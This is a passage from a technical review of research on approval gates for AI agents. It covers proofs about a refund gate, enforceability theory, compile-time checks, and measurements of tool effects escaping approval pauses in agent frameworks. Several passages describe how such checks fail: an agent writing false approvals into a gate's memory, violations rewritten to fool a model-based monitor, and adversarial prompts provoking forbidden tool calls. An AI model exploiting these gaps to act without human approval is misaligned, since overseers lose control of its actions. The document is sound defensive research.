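A comparison that finds no differences is informative only if it could have detected one. To test this, Khan deliberately put five faults into the gate, such as swapping the verdicts for approval and rejection. The exhaustive comparison caught four. Loom caught the fifth, which weakened a check that matters only when a decision and a cancellation happen at the same moment.

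The proofs also leave out the compiler, the standard library, the network connection and the code that translates messages. Most faults in these parts would lose or garble a request, leaving the refund unpaid. The two exceptions Khan names are a translation error that changes a verdict on its way to the wrapper and a faulty collection that gives the wrong result when checked for an identity. In a test with 180,000 malformed messages, none produced a release.

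In the TLA+ model, any decision can arrive at any time from anyone. The proofs therefore cover a timer that automatically rejects a refund if nobody has decided within an hour. A shop that doesn't want customers to get stuck could use such a timer instead of the wrapper that pays after 30 seconds. Because the model allows decisions from anyone, the proofs don't show that a decision came from the shop's staff. SoundGate checks a cryptographic tag on each decision, but somebody who has stolen the secret used to create the tag can approve refunds.

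### Which orders can any gate enforce?

P1 to P4 are all rules about events that must not happen. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asked whether a gate for agents can enforce any other kind of rule. In Ray's model, a policy *P* is the set of all infinite sequences of actions that it permits. It is a safety property if every forbidden sequence has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

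*x* ∉ *P* implies that there is an *n* such that, for every continuation *y*, *x*₁ … *x*ₙ *y* ∉ *P*.

"Approve before pay" is a safety property because once a payment has gone out without approval, nothing that happens later can make the sequence acceptable. "Every payment is eventually confirmed" is not a safety property, because any finite beginning can still be continued into an acceptable sequence. For example, if the confirmation is a receipt to the customer, the receipt may still come however long the customer has waited.

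According to Ray, Schneider showed in 2000 that execution monitors, which watch an ordinary program's steps and stop it before a violation, can enforce only safety properties. In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described the edit automaton, a more powerful mechanism that can also suppress an action and insert it later.

Ray's gate sees the effects that have happened so far and the action the agent proposes. It must then allow the action, block it or substitute another, before anything irreversible happens. A satisfactory gate has to meet two requirements:

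- **Soundness:** whatever the agent proposes, the effects that go out never violate the policy.
- **Transparency:** if the agent's proposals comply with the policy, the gate lets each of them through unchanged when it comes.

A gate that blocks everything is sound but not transparent. By Ray's Theorem 1, a gate can meet both requirements exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory is sufficient to recognise which finite beginnings are still acceptable. (The theorem excludes the empty policy, which permits nothing at all.)

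If the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognise acceptable beginnings, the gate blocks exactly the actions that would lead to an unacceptable one. Now suppose the policy is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden infinite sequence whose every finite beginning could still continue into an allowed one. If the agent proposes that sequence step by step, the gate can never block a step, because the agent might still go on to comply, and transparency would then require the gate to allow the step. The gate therefore allows the whole forbidden sequence, so it is not sound.

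"Approve before pay" passes the test. Ray constructs a gate for a rule of the same form, which requires a user to authenticate before access. The gate needs one flag to record whether the user has authenticated and one memory cell to hold the user's identity, which it compares with the identity in each request. A gate for refunds would store the approved order and amount instead of an identity. P2, P3 and P4 also need only a finite record of past events. Ray's examples include a rule like P4, that an assistant must send nothing after its user revokes access.

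The theorem assumes that the facts the gate consults are correct. An agent that could write "the customer service manager has approved this" into the gate's memory would defeat any rule about approvals. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that compiles written policies into gates, therefore fills its store of facts only from tool results and what the user has written, never from the agent's statements. It also uses up each confirmation when the agent acts on it, so the agent needs a new one to try again after a failure.

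Correct facts are harder to obtain when a model has to judge them, for example whether an e-mail promises a customer money and so needs approval. In one of Ray's experiments, a small language model rated how likely proposed actions were to violate a policy, with a threshold set to miss at most 10% of violations. The model missed 3.7% of violations as originally written, but 88.9% after they were rewritten to look safe. The theorem still describes what the gate would do with correct answers, but the gate would rarely have received correct answers about the rewritten violations.

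A policy that a gate can enforce may also be hard to check for mistakes in advance. Ray proves that if a policy language has two counters that can go up and down, no program can decide for every policy whether it would ever block anything. The proof turns an arbitrary computation into a policy that blocks an action only if the computation halts, so such a program would solve the halting problem, which is undecidable. A program can decide the question for a simpler language whose counters only go up. That language still covers spending caps, rate limits and revoked access, so a shop could write its refund rules in it and use software to find the ones that never apply.

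### What changes if the gate can hold an effect

SoundGate can also put an action on hold, which Ray's gate cannot do, but "approve before pay" is enforceable without holds. A gate without them would refuse the refund, record the approval when it came, and allow the refund when the agent proposed it again. With a hold, the agent only has to propose the refund once.

Holding actions does make a difference for the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed", which Ray uses in Proposition 1 to show that gates without holds can enforce less than edit automata. If such a gate allows the payment, it cannot take the payment back when no confirmation follows. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with any agent that would have confirmed it. An edit automaton holds the payment until the confirmation arrives, then sends both. If the confirmation never arrives, the payment is never sent and the rule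 is not broken.

With real payments, this solution works only if two further conditions hold. First, the agent must be able to write the confirmation before the payment is made. If the confirmation has to quote the provider's transaction number, the agent can't write it until the payment is made, and the gate won't release the payment until the confirmation is written, so neither can proceed. Some systems give the agent a stand-in result during a hold, but an invented transaction number is useless in a confirmation. Second, the confirmation must not fail after the payment has gone out. If the mail server is down at that moment, the customer has paid but has no confirmation, despite the hold.

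Holding can also change the order of effects. If the agent proposes the refund and then an e-mail announcing it, SoundGate holds the refund and releases the e-mail, which produces the false promise described earlier. "No announcement before the refund" is a safety property, so a gate that records all effects of a run could enforce it. SoundGate checks each identity separately, so it cannot hold the e-mail until the refund is released.

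A gate also cannot enforce a deadline, even when the deadline is a safety property. "Every payment is confirmed within ten minutes" is a safety property because a violation is final once the ten minutes are over, but no gate can stop time from passing. Ray credits Basin and colleagues (2013) with separating the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. A gate can only observe human approval, so it can make the refund wait for approval but cannot make anyone give it.

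### Making a skipped gate a compile error

SoundGate's guarantee fails if a developer forgets a wrapper, and the compiler gives no warning. *Typestate-Enforced Agent Loops* (2026) describes Symbiont, an agent runtime that turns one version of this mistake into a compiler error. Symbiont uses typestate, a programming technique in which a value's type records which phase the program has reached.

The runtime's published source code, Symbi 1.14.3, divides each turn of the agent into four phases: reasoning, policy check, tool dispatch and observation. The function that runs tools exists only for a loop in the dispatch phase, and a loop enters that phase by going through the policy check. A program that calls this function straight after the reasoning phase does not compile, because the function doesn't exist for a loop of that type.

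Each step also consumes the value it receives, so Rust's ownership rules prevent the program from using that value again. The step produces a new value that contains the approved actions. *Typestate-Enforced Agent Loops* argues that a program therefore cannot get one action approved and run another in its place. Five small test programs each attempt an illegal step, and a test passes if the compiler rejects the program with the expected message.

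The design also handles actions that the model proposes in parallel. Symbi's code checks all of a turn's actions against the policy, one after another, before any tool runs. If the check waits for a person to decide about the refund, the order lookup from the same turn waits too. This prevents any action in that turn from taking effect during the wait, but it also delays harmless work. SoundGate avoids this delay by holding actions separately.

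The types guarantee that the check runs, but not that its decision is correct. The developer supplies the policy gate, and a gate that allows everything compiles as well as a strict one. The release page for Symbiont's *symbi 1.14.1* lists a fail-closed policy gate among the defaults that followed a security audit. The types could not have set that default, because they determine only when the program consults the gate.

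The paper states its guarantee under five assumptions and leaves several matters to other defences. The policy has to be correct, the tools have to do what they claim, and the software's dependencies must not misuse "unsafe" Rust or code in other languages, where the compiler's protections are weaker or absent. *Open Agent Trust Stack (OATS)* (Wanger, 2026), the specification that the runtime follows, adds that the guarantee does not cover code that bypasses the loop, such as a refund function that another part of the program calls directly. Wanger relies on sandboxing and network isolation to stop such calls.

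The paper also reports 874 runs in which adversarial prompts led models to attempt 263 forbidden tool calls, none of which executed. Those runs test the policy's verdicts, while the compiler tests concern the order of approval and action.

### A verified core that runs in production

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, narrowed the gap between model and code by writing the core of their permission system in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. Their proofs are about the same functions that are compiled to check an agent's calls, whereas SoundGate's proofs are about a model that the Rust code has to match.

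In Agenra's main example, an agent may send the public part of a report to Alice once. When the agent proposes the e-mail, the Lean core checks where the text came from, whether the address is the one from the company directory, and whether any sends remain. If a rule requires approval, the core also checks for a permit for that exact call. It then deducts the send from the quota and uses up the permit before the surrounding Python program calls the mail tool. If the tool fails, the send stays deducted and the permit stays used, so a retry needs new authority.

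When an agent can use up its permissions, widening one of them can block a legitimate sequence of actions and allow a harmful one. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues illustrate this with deletions, and it applies equally to refunds. Suppose the shop grants one refund for order B and then one for order A, and the system always uses the first grant that fits. The agent can refund A and then B. Now a manager widens the first grant to cover either order. The refund for A uses that grant, and the remaining grant doesn't cover B. The agent can also now refund A twice, once under each grant.

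Agenra can therefore certify that a change of policy keeps every previously permitted sequence possible. The researchers wrote 51 changes as tests, and the checks certified all 21 that did so and none of the 30 that did not. A certified change can still be unsafe. Raising the quota in the report example from one e-mail to two keeps every old sequence possible, but also lets the agent send the report twice if it gets a second approval.

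The Lean proofs do not cover the mail tool. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues list the Python code that translates policies, passes messages to the core and calls the tools among the parts they trust without proof. Like SoundGate's wrapper, this code must run the tool only after the core has allowed the call. An error in it could send the e-mail before the core allows it, even though every theorem about the core would still be true.

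Their proofs also assume that each call finishes before the next begins. If an application used Agenra with a framework that starts several tools in parallel, it would have to queue the calls for the proofs to apply. SoundGate's TLC and Loom checks establish less about the deployed code, but they cover requests that arrive at the same time.

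## Do the approval pauses built into agent frameworks hold effects back?

A developer who wants refunds to wait for approval can use the approval pause built into many agent frameworks, which stops the agent at a chosen point, saves its state and waits for a decision. Khan tested whether these pauses also stop the agent's effects. In every tested framework with such a pause, an action in a parallel branch went ahead while the run waited for approval. In LangGraph, which Khan studied most closely, the pause did hold back every action that came after it on its own branch.

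### What Khan tested and found

Khan chose six open-source frameworks for the variety of their designs rather than their popularity. Five of them have an approval pause, and those five start parallel work in four different ways. LangGraph.js, a port of LangGraph, shares its design but runs in JavaScript.

Each test, or probe, is a very small workflow in which ordinary functions stand in for the agent's steps. It needs no language model because it tests what the framework does with a given plan, regardless of who or what proposed it. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, where each step is a model turn, a script supplies the turn. The effect is a line that a function appends to a log at the point where a real tool would commit. Before running each probe, Khan defined its violation predicate, a yes-or-no condition such as "the effect happens while the run is waiting for approval", and the probe returns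 only whether that condition was met.

In the table, "yes" means that the violation occurred.

| Framework and version | Source of parallel work | Effect during the approval pause | Effect repeated after resuming | Effect after cancellation | Effect after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Graph nodes in one step | Yes | Yes | Thread: yes; coroutine: no | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows (core 0.14.23) | Events | Yes | No | Thread: yes | No |
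| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Messages to several recipients | Yes | No | Thread: yes; coroutine: no | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Tool calls in one model turn | Yes | No | Thread: yes; coroutine: no | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Roles and tasks | No such pause | Not tested | Thread: yes | No, but see below |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Graph nodes in one step | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CrewAI falls outside the approval axis because it asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no pause that could hold the tool's effects back. LangGraph.js shares LangGraph's design, so the two count as one, leaving four independent designs that failed. Khan leaves open whether they failed because their designers made the same choice or because they all build on similar tools for asynchronous code.

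Each verdict was the same in at least three separate environments. A "yes" is therefore reliable for the version tested, but a "no" shows only that one small workflow behaved correctly.

A rejection after the leak also came too late in all five frameworks. Khan tested this separately but doesn't count it as an independent fault, because a rejection can't prevent an effect that has already happened.

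The other columns vary more. LangGraph and its port resume by running the paused node again from its start, so any effect the node produced before requesting approval happens again. The three frameworks with clean results keep a record of completed work and don't redo it.

Whether a cancellation works depends on how the programmer wrote the tool. Python can interrupt a coroutine, a function that hands control back to the scheduler whenever it waits. It cannot interrupt a blocking call on a worker thread, so that call finishes and its effect occurs after the caller has seen the run stop. JavaScript cannot interrupt a promise, its standard form of asynchronous work, so in LangGraph.js even ordinary asynchronous code keeps running after a cancellation. The staff member who clicks "cancel" usually doesn't know which kind of tool is running.

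The frameworks differ most in how they handle timeouts. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program, and the effects still occurred after it expired. CrewAI passes the strict test, but only because it waits for the overdue work to finish and take effect before reporting the timeout. The OpenAI Agents SDK doesn't allow a time limit on a tool that it couldn't stop, which shows that a framework can avoid offering a limit it can't enforce.

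### How a refund escapes the pause

Suppose the shop's developer builds the support agent in LangGraph and draws two arrows from the node that assesses the complaint. One leads to `ask_staff`, which requests approval for the case, and the other leads to `refund`, which calls the payment provider. The developer expects the request to stop the whole graph until somebody answers. The following happens instead:

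1. The assessment finishes, and both nodes are ready. LangGraph starts them together in one superstep, a batch of nodes that must all finish before the next batch begins.
2. `ask_staff` calls the function `interrupt()`. As LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, explains in its documentation, this function raises a special exception that tells the runtime to pause.
3. `refund` keeps running, because the exception suspends only the node that raised it.
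4. `refund` sends its request, and the provider pays out $120.
5. The superstep ends. LangGraph returns control to the shop's program, which now shows the case to a member of staff.
6. The member of staff rejects the refund, but the customer already has the money.

LangGraph is designed to let other branches keep running when one branch raises an interrupt. In the LangChain forum thread *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, a user named gui wanted a failed security check to stop an agent running in parallel. The reply explained that LangGraph cancels all running sibling nodes when a node raises an ordinary exception, but not when it raises an interrupt, because interrupts are meant for pausing and resuming.

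The member of staff sees the question only after the superstep has ended, so reacting faster would not help. Khan found that in every framework that leaked, the effect was complete before any program that could deliver a decision regained control. Khan also varied the length of the pause, running a LangGraph workflow 20 times at each of five lengths from zero to two seconds, and the effect escaped in all 100 runs.

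The LangGraph test used a line in a log in place of a real payment, so Khan repeated it with a tool that sent an actual web request to a local server. The request arrived 512 milliseconds before the rejection, which was issued by a script. A person would have taken longer. The leak also occurred when live models chose the actions, in 215 of 1,200 runs on tasks that Khan selected because they tend to trigger it.

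### Where LangGraph's pause does hold

The authored probes show that effects can leak, but not which ones are at risk, so Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows. Each was a tree of three to eight nodes, with one approval request at a random position and one to three effects. The remaining nodes only read data. Whether an effect leaked depended entirely on its position relative to the request.

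| Position of the effect | Happened during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel branch, same superstep as the request | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel branch, later superstep | 0 of 331 |
| Downstream of the request | 0 of 363 |

Effects that ran before the workflow reached the request are not in the table, because no pause existed yet.

The middle row shows that an interrupt stops other branches only from the next superstep on. Another forum user, MSJavaScript, in *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, wanted one part of a workflow to wait while the rest continued. The answer was that `interrupt()` pauses a whole run, so LangGraph cannot pause one node while the others continue. The pause therefore stops harmless work in later supersteps, which this user wanted to keep running, but still lets the shop's refund go out in the current superstep.

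The pattern is so regular that the sample size hardly matters, but the sweep covered only LangGraph workflows with no rejoining branches and no simultaneous approval requests.

As the bottom row shows, LangGraph holds the refund if the developer moves `refund` behind `ask_staff`, so that the only path to the payment goes through the approval request. The leak requires a consequential action alongside that request. Developers can easily find and move such an action in a graph they have drawn by hand.

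The problem is harder to find when the model decides which actions to run together. In Khan's probe of the OpenAI Agents SDK, one model turn contains a call that needs approval and another effect. The SDK pauses for approval of the first but runs the second. Suppose the shop requires approval for refunds but has forgotten to require it for replacement orders, and the model proposes both in one turn. A staff member who recognises the complaint as fraud can stop the refund, but the agent has already ordered the replacement.

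### Did the documentation promise more?

The makers of these frameworks could reply that they never promised to hold back parallel branches, because a parallel step is meant to run branches independently and an approval request in one branch does not apply to the others. LangGraph's documentation partly supports this defence. LangChain advises developers to place side effects after `interrupt()` calls, and developers who do so get the behaviour in the bottom row of the sweep.

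But LangChain also introduces interrupts as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points", and says that a call to `interrupt()` suspends the graph's execution at that exact point. LangChain's *Interrupts*, the corresponding page for LangGraph.js, has the same opening. A reader would naturally take this to mean that the whole graph pauses. Khan found no warning in any of the frameworks' documentation that sibling effects continue during a pause.

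That omission matters more because LangChain does warn about the repeated effect. It explains in its documentation that a node restarts from the beginning after a pause, and tells developers to make any side effect before the pause safe to repeat. A developer who reads this can prepare for a repeated refund, but won't learn that a parallel branch can issue one before approval.

Khan also cites an issue that a LangGraph maintainer filed about a missing barrier for multiple interrupts, as a sign that the maintainers intended something stronger. This is weak evidence. As Khan describes it, the issue is that a node with two open approval requests runs again after only one answer, because LangGraph doesn't store which answer belongs to which request. A maintainer could want that fixed without having meant an interrupt to hold back other branches.

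The defence therefore answers the charge that LangGraph is broken, but Khan claims only that there is a mismatch between what operators are led to expect and what they get. The shop still can't rely on the defence because, whatever the documentation promised, the pause by itself doesn't make the refund wait for approval when the two are in parallel branches.

### Would a more robust engine help?

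Companies that need workflows to survive crashes often use a durable-execution engine, which records each finished step so that a restarted workflow can continue where it stopped. Khan ran the same four kinds of test on Temporal (server 1.31.2), one of the best-known engines. Khan limited each activity (Temporal's term for a unit of outside work) to one attempt so that automatic retries would not affect the results.

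Temporal avoided repeating an effect in Khan's test. Khan let an activity commit its effect, shut down the worker program during the wait for approval, and had a new worker rebuild the workflow from its recorded history. The new worker read the activity's result from that history instead of running the activity again, so the effect happened only once.

Temporal's approval pause had the same gap as those in the agent frameworks. Khan started an approval wait in parallel with an activity that had an effect, and the effect occurred while the workflow's status showed that it was awaiting a decision. Temporal's documentation doesn't imply that a wait in one branch pauses the others, so Khan reports the behaviour without claiming that it contradicts the documentation.

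Cancellation worked only for an activity that sent heartbeats, the regular signals through which Temporal delivers a cancellation. An activity that sent no heartbeats committed its effect after the caller had seen the run cancelled, and an activity that overran its time limit committed its effect after the timeout was reported. Temporal documents both behaviours.

Elsewhere in the paper, Khan recommends such engines for new systems, arguing that deterministic replay "solves this by construction". The experiment supports that advice only for repeated effects. A shop that moved its agent to Temporal would still need something to hold the refund during the pause.

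### Serialise, leak or ask a separate component

The same gap in so many designs suggests a common cause, and Khan offers a short argument about what any framework must choose between. It rests on two assumptions:

- **A1.** Branches of one step can run at the same time, and the effects of each branch commit independently of the others.
- **A2.** An approval request suspends only its own branch, and no decision can arrive until control has returned to the program that started the run.

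Whenever a step then contains both an action that awaits approval and a sibling with an effect, at least one of these must be true:

- **Serialisation.** No sibling effect commits until every approval request in the step has an answer, so branches with effects no longer run in parallel.
- **Leak.** Some sibling effect commits during the pause.
- **Separate admission.** Each effect waits for a verdict from a component that looks up the state of the decision when the effect is about to happen, and that the step's own schedule does not control.

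By A1, `refund` can reach its commit point while the question to staff is open, and by A2 the question stays open until the step returns control. If nothing delays the refund until staff answer, it leaks. If the step's schedule delays it, the refund has to queue behind the request, which is serialisation. If something else delays it, that is a separate admission component.

Khan calls this a map of the design space and not a formal impossibility theorem. That is fair, because the three cases cover all the possibilities almost by definition. The argument is still useful because it rules out a framework that keeps its effects fully parallel, leaves all waiting to the step's schedule and still has a pause that holds every effect.

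Khan's proof seems to overstate the delay that serialisation requires. It assumes that a schedule which delays one sibling with an effect delays all of them, but a scheduler that knew which tools need approval could postpone only those and let the rest run. Under A2, it would have to move the refund to a later superstep, since no answer can come during the current one. The random sweep suggests that this would work in LangGraph, where the pause held back every effect in a later superstep.

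A2 also describes a choice that a framework could make differently. If staff received the question while the step was still running, a quick answer might sometimes arrive before the refund went out. That would be an improvement, but it wouldn't guarantee that the refund waits for approval.

LangGraph could treat an interrupt like an ordinary exception and cancel the sibling branches, but that would not guarantee that effects come only after approval either. According to the reply to gui, such a cancellation is "racy" when a security check runs beside an agent, because some of the agent's output may already have reached the user. Similarly, the refund request may leave before `ask_staff` raises its interrupt, and cancellation would not stop a refund tool running on a worker thread.

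### Does the gate have to be outside the framework?

The argument requires a component that the step's schedule doesn't control, but that component can be part of the framework. Khan accepts this and defends an external gate on practical grounds. A company that runs several frameworks can maintain one gate for all of them instead of waiting for each project to release a fix and keep it working.

LangGraph already offers something close to an internal version. LangChain describes putting `interrupt()` inside a tool, so that the tool pauses for approval whenever the agent calls it. The shop's refund tool could pause first and contact the provider only after approval. The refund would then wait whichever branch it was in, because the instruction to wait is in the tool's own code, as it is in the wrapper in Khan's design.

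Khan's matrix has no column for this arrangement. The sweep gives good reason to expect that it holds the refund, since no effect downstream of an interrupt escaped. But this depends on LangGraph matching each answer to the right request when several are open. Khan reports that the maintainers closed three faults in the handling of parallel interrupts in January 2026, but the more general issue about multiple interrupts was still open in July. If LangGraph delivered the approval for a $20 refund to the tool that was waiting to send $120, the $120 refund would go out even though nobody had approved it.

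LangChain's documentation also advises developers on workflows whose approvals are handled in an external system. They should treat the answer that resumes the graph as a sign that the operator has returned, not as the approval. The workflow should then look up the job's status in the external system and pause again if the decision is still pending. As with Khan's gate, the framework handles the pause, and another system controls whether the action may happen.

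### Repairing the six frameworks

Khan tested the external gate, SoundGate, by wrapping it around the tools in each framework and repeating the scenarios that had failed. These covered 15 kinds of failure, two or three per framework, including CrewAI's failures on cancellation and timeout. SoundGate prevented the unwanted effect in every case, in all five repetitions.

In LangGraph, SoundGate held the sibling's effect during a real `interrupt()` pause, and a rejection prevented the effect. SoundGate also blocked the duplicate that LangGraph submitted after resuming and a late attempt from a thread that kept running after a cancellation. In Temporal, it held an effect at the activity boundary while the workflow waited for approval.

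The wrapper takes 22 lines of Python or 42 of JavaScript, and Khan didn't have to change any framework's source code. A real company would have more work to do than the line count suggests, because it first has to find every tool that needs a wrapper.

The person who built the gate also wrote the scripted plans used in these tests. Neither the scripting nor the authorship is a serious objection here, because the wrapper's code sends nothing without a release, so the outcome was expected. The runs confirm that the wrapper fits into six frameworks without their schedulers bypassing it.

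The repair also depends on how the developer marks each action. In the approval scenario, both parallel actions were marked as needing approval, and SoundGate held both. With SoundGate, the branch or superstep in which an action runs no longer matters, but the shop that forgot to mark replacement orders as needing approval would still send the replacement without it.

### The right actions in the wrong order

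Parallel tool calls can cause harm even when nobody has asked for an approval. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, examined ToolNode, LangGraph's standard component for running the tool calls in a model's turn. In the version examined, LangGraph 1.2.5, ToolNode starts all the calls at once, and each takes effect when it finishes. The effects therefore occur in order of completion, which may differ from the order in which the model issued the calls.

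Khan gave models a task with five steps that depend on one another: create a database, set up its structure, fill it with data, build a search index and switch on live traffic. The prompt did not tell the models to work in parallel. When a model issued all five calls in one turn, the fastest took effect first, and live traffic went to a database that didn't exist yet.

How often this happened depended on the model:

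- GPT-4o mini issued several calls together in all 30 turns, and their effects came out of order in 22.
- Llama 3.2 did so in 3 of 30 turns, with 2 out of order.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 issued one call at a time in all 60 of its turns, so no reordering could occur.

These are small or older models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Effects are more likely to come out of order when a turn has more calls. If *n* calls finish in random order, the chance that they finish in the order they were issued is 1/*n*!, which is one in 2 for two calls and one in 120 for five. GPT-4o mini's effects came out of order in 4 of 12 turns with two calls and in all 18 turns with five. When Khan gave every tool the same running time, the order was always correct.

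The transcript looked correct in all 33 turns with several calls, because ToolNode returns results in the order of the calls, whatever the order of the effects. A developer who checked it would conclude that the database existed before the traffic arrived. Anyone who infers the order of an approval and a refund from an agent's transcript could make the same mistake.

Khan's remedy is to run the calls one at a time. Before this change, 24 of the 33 turns with several calls came out of order. Afterward none did, as expected, since each call starts only after the previous one finishes. The experiment used real model output and the real ToolNode but simulated the tools with timed delays, so it shows that the fault exists but not how often it does damage.

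Even when calls run in order, an effect can happen before approval. If the model places the refund before the call that asks for approval, the refund goes out before anybody sees the request. Serialisation in Khan's trichotomy is stricter because it requires every effect in the step to wait for the answer, wherever it is in the list. SoundGate doesn't enforce an order among different effects, so a shop that needs both approval and the right order has to enforce both.

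Database researchers have long had names for such failures, and *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) applies their approach to agents. It lists eight ways a workflow's outside effects can go wrong even when every tool call succeeds. For example, an action may happen twice, or an abandoned branch may leave effects behind. According to the paper, current agent runtimes prevent only some of the eight, which is consistent with the mix of failures and clean results in Khan's matrix.

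### Changes since the measurement

Khan tested LangGraph 1.2.7, and by 20 November 2026 the current version was LangChain's *langgraph 1.2.24*. According to Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 1.2.23 corrected the state that some tool calls receive and removed some faulty warnings. The notes list no change in that version to how an interrupt affects its siblings. Another version released since 1.2.7 could have changed this, but LangChain's November documentation still doesn't mention sibling effects. According to that documentation, a paused node still restarts from the beginning, so the repeated effect remains part of the design.

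LangChain has improved the approval request. Since LangGraph 1.2.12, developers can specify the form an answer must take, and LangGraph rejects answers that don't fit. The company also added a mode to version 1.4.6 of its LangChain library, which is built on LangGraph. In this mode, every tool call that needs approval raises its own interrupt, and staff answer each interrupt by its identifier. The company recommends the mode for new agents and plans to make it the default. The mode makes an approval less likely to reach the wrong refund, but it applies only to calls that the developer has marked. The company doesn't mention holding back the unmarked calls beside them in its release note.

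Khan's results for the other frameworks also apply only to the versions in the table, and a later release may have closed any of the gaps. A company can check its own version by running Khan's probes, which need neither a model nor an API key. Khan hopes the frameworks' developers will adopt similar tests, so that a pause that holds effects back in one release still does so in the next.

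## How often do real models and users meet the failure?

Khan wrote the plans that the probes follow, so the probes show that an effect can escape an approval pause but not how often this happens. In a deployed agent, the frequency depends on how often the model emits a gated call beside another call in one turn, how often the framework then lets an effect through during the pause, and which tasks the agent receives. If task *t* makes up a share *w*ₜ of the agent's runs, then

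P(leak) = Σₜ *w*ₜ × P(emitted | *t*) × P(leak | emitted)

Khan measured P(emitted | *t*) for ten tasks and P(leak | emitted) on three frameworks, but has no data on the share *w*ₜ of each task in real deployments. Those shares matter a great deal, because the same model can emit the pattern in most runs of one task and in none of another.

### How often models emit the pattern

In the shop's case, the pattern would be the model requesting the refund and an order lookup in the same turn. Khan tested for this pattern with ten authored tasks. Five asked for a single result, and five had the form "look up X and then do Y". Each task gave the model one consequential tool and two tools that only read data. The prompts didn't name any tools or suggest doing things at the same time. Each model attempted each task 100 times. A run ended at the first turn that contained the consequential call, which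 Khan never executed.

The percentages below are shares of the runs in which the model called the consequential tool.

| Model | Released | Route to the model | Pattern emitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | OpenRouter | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | OpenRouter | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | OpenRouter | Near 0%, unreadable |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | Google | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2025 | OpenRouter | Near 0%, unreadable |
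| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2026 | DeepSeek | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | OpenRouter | Near 0%, unreadable |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | Together AI | 8% |

Three models accessed through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface, had near-zero rates. To test whether caution explained this, Khan removed the consequential tool from one task and left the two harmless ones. GPT-4o still called both in one turn in 12 of 15 trials, but the other three models never did so in 90 trials. Caution cannot explain that result, since both remaining tools were harmless. Either the shared interface suppressed parallel calls or these models tend to make one call at a time, and the test doesn't show which.

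Khan therefore tried a second route for each. Llama, served by Together AI, emitted the pattern in 64 of 769 runs, excluding 117 in which it called tools that did not exist, so its near-zero rate had come from the first route. DeepSeek never emitted the pattern in 975 runs on the company's own interface, which puts its true rate on these tasks below about 0.4%. Gemini emitted it in 17 of 1,000 runs, all on one task. The second route used newer versions of Gemini and DeepSeek, so these results do not correct the OpenRouter figures for the older versions. In a smaller, earlier pilot on the companies' own interfaces, GPT-4o had emitted the pattern in 15% of runs and Claude in 3%, close to their later rates.

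The averages depend as much on the ten tasks as on the models. GPT-4o emitted the pattern in 75 of 100 runs of a cleanup task and 40 of 100 runs of an offboarding task, which together account for about four fifths of its total. Nearly all of Claude's cases came from a transfer task, where it emitted the pattern in 34 of 100 runs and GPT-4o never did. Llama's rate, like GPT-4o's, was highest on the cleanup task, at 57 of the 63 runs in which it called the consequential tool. A shop could not use any of these averages to predict how its own agent would behave when handling refunds.

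### From emission to leak

Khan then connected live models to LangGraph for three of the tasks that had led to the pattern. When a model produced the pattern, the program ran a workflow with an approval request in one branch and the consequential action in a parallel branch. The program recorded whether the action took effect during the pause, first without SoundGate and then with it.

| Model | Runs | Leaks without the gate | Leaks with the gate |
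|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 300 | 133 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 300 | 26 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 300 | 56 | 0 |
| DeepSeek (`deepseek-chat`) | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,200 | 215 | 0 |

Khan repeated the GPT-4o runs on two other frameworks and found 121 leaks in 300 runs on LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 in 300 on LangGraph.js. Again, every emitted pattern leaked without the gate and none leaked with it, bringing the total without the gate to 479 leaks from 479 patterns across the three frameworks. Khan expected this result because the pause suspends only its own branch. Without the gate, the leak rate therefore depends on how often a model emits the pattern.

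The overall rate of about 18% applies only to tasks chosen to trigger the pattern. Only 215 of the 1,200 runs behind the zero in the last column tested the gate. In the other 985, the model never emitted the pattern, so the gate had no leak to prevent. Zero failures in 215 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.4% at 95% confidence. The wrapper's code is stronger evidence than this count that the gate prevents leaks.

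The 100% leak rate also depends on how Khan built the workflow. The models had emitted a consequential call alongside a harmless read, and the workflow put the approval request and the consequential call in separate branches, as happens when a developer draws `ask_staff` and `refund` as parallel nodes. If the refund tool itself asks for approval before it contacts the provider, the same model turn should be safe, because the refund waits and only the order lookup goes ahead. The exposure rates overstate the danger for a shop built that way. A bigger concern for such a shop is a turn with two consequential calls, only one of which needs approval.

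These runs used instrumented tools instead of real ones, but Khan's test with a real web request had the same outcome. With SoundGate in place, no request reached the server. Khan built the workflow for that test from two documented LangGraph features and did not find it in a published template, so the test does not show that developers commonly build such workflows.

### Tasks that Khan did not write

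Khan used τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations for a retailer and an airline, to see how models behave on tasks not designed to produce the pattern. GPT-4o and Claude produced 431 turns with tool calls. About one turn in seven contained several calls, and almost all of those only read data. Khan counted 71 turns that included a gated call, and none of them also included a harmless read.

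This result suggests that the authored tasks exaggerate how often the pattern occurs. GPT-4o accounts for 52 of the 71 batches, and none of its batches showed the pattern. If the batches were independent, that would be compatible with a true rate of up to 5.6%, well below the 14% on the authored tasks. At that rate, a shop whose agent proposes 100,000 refunds a year could still see more than 5,000 of them arrive in the same batch as a lookup, and the benchmark might still contain no cases.

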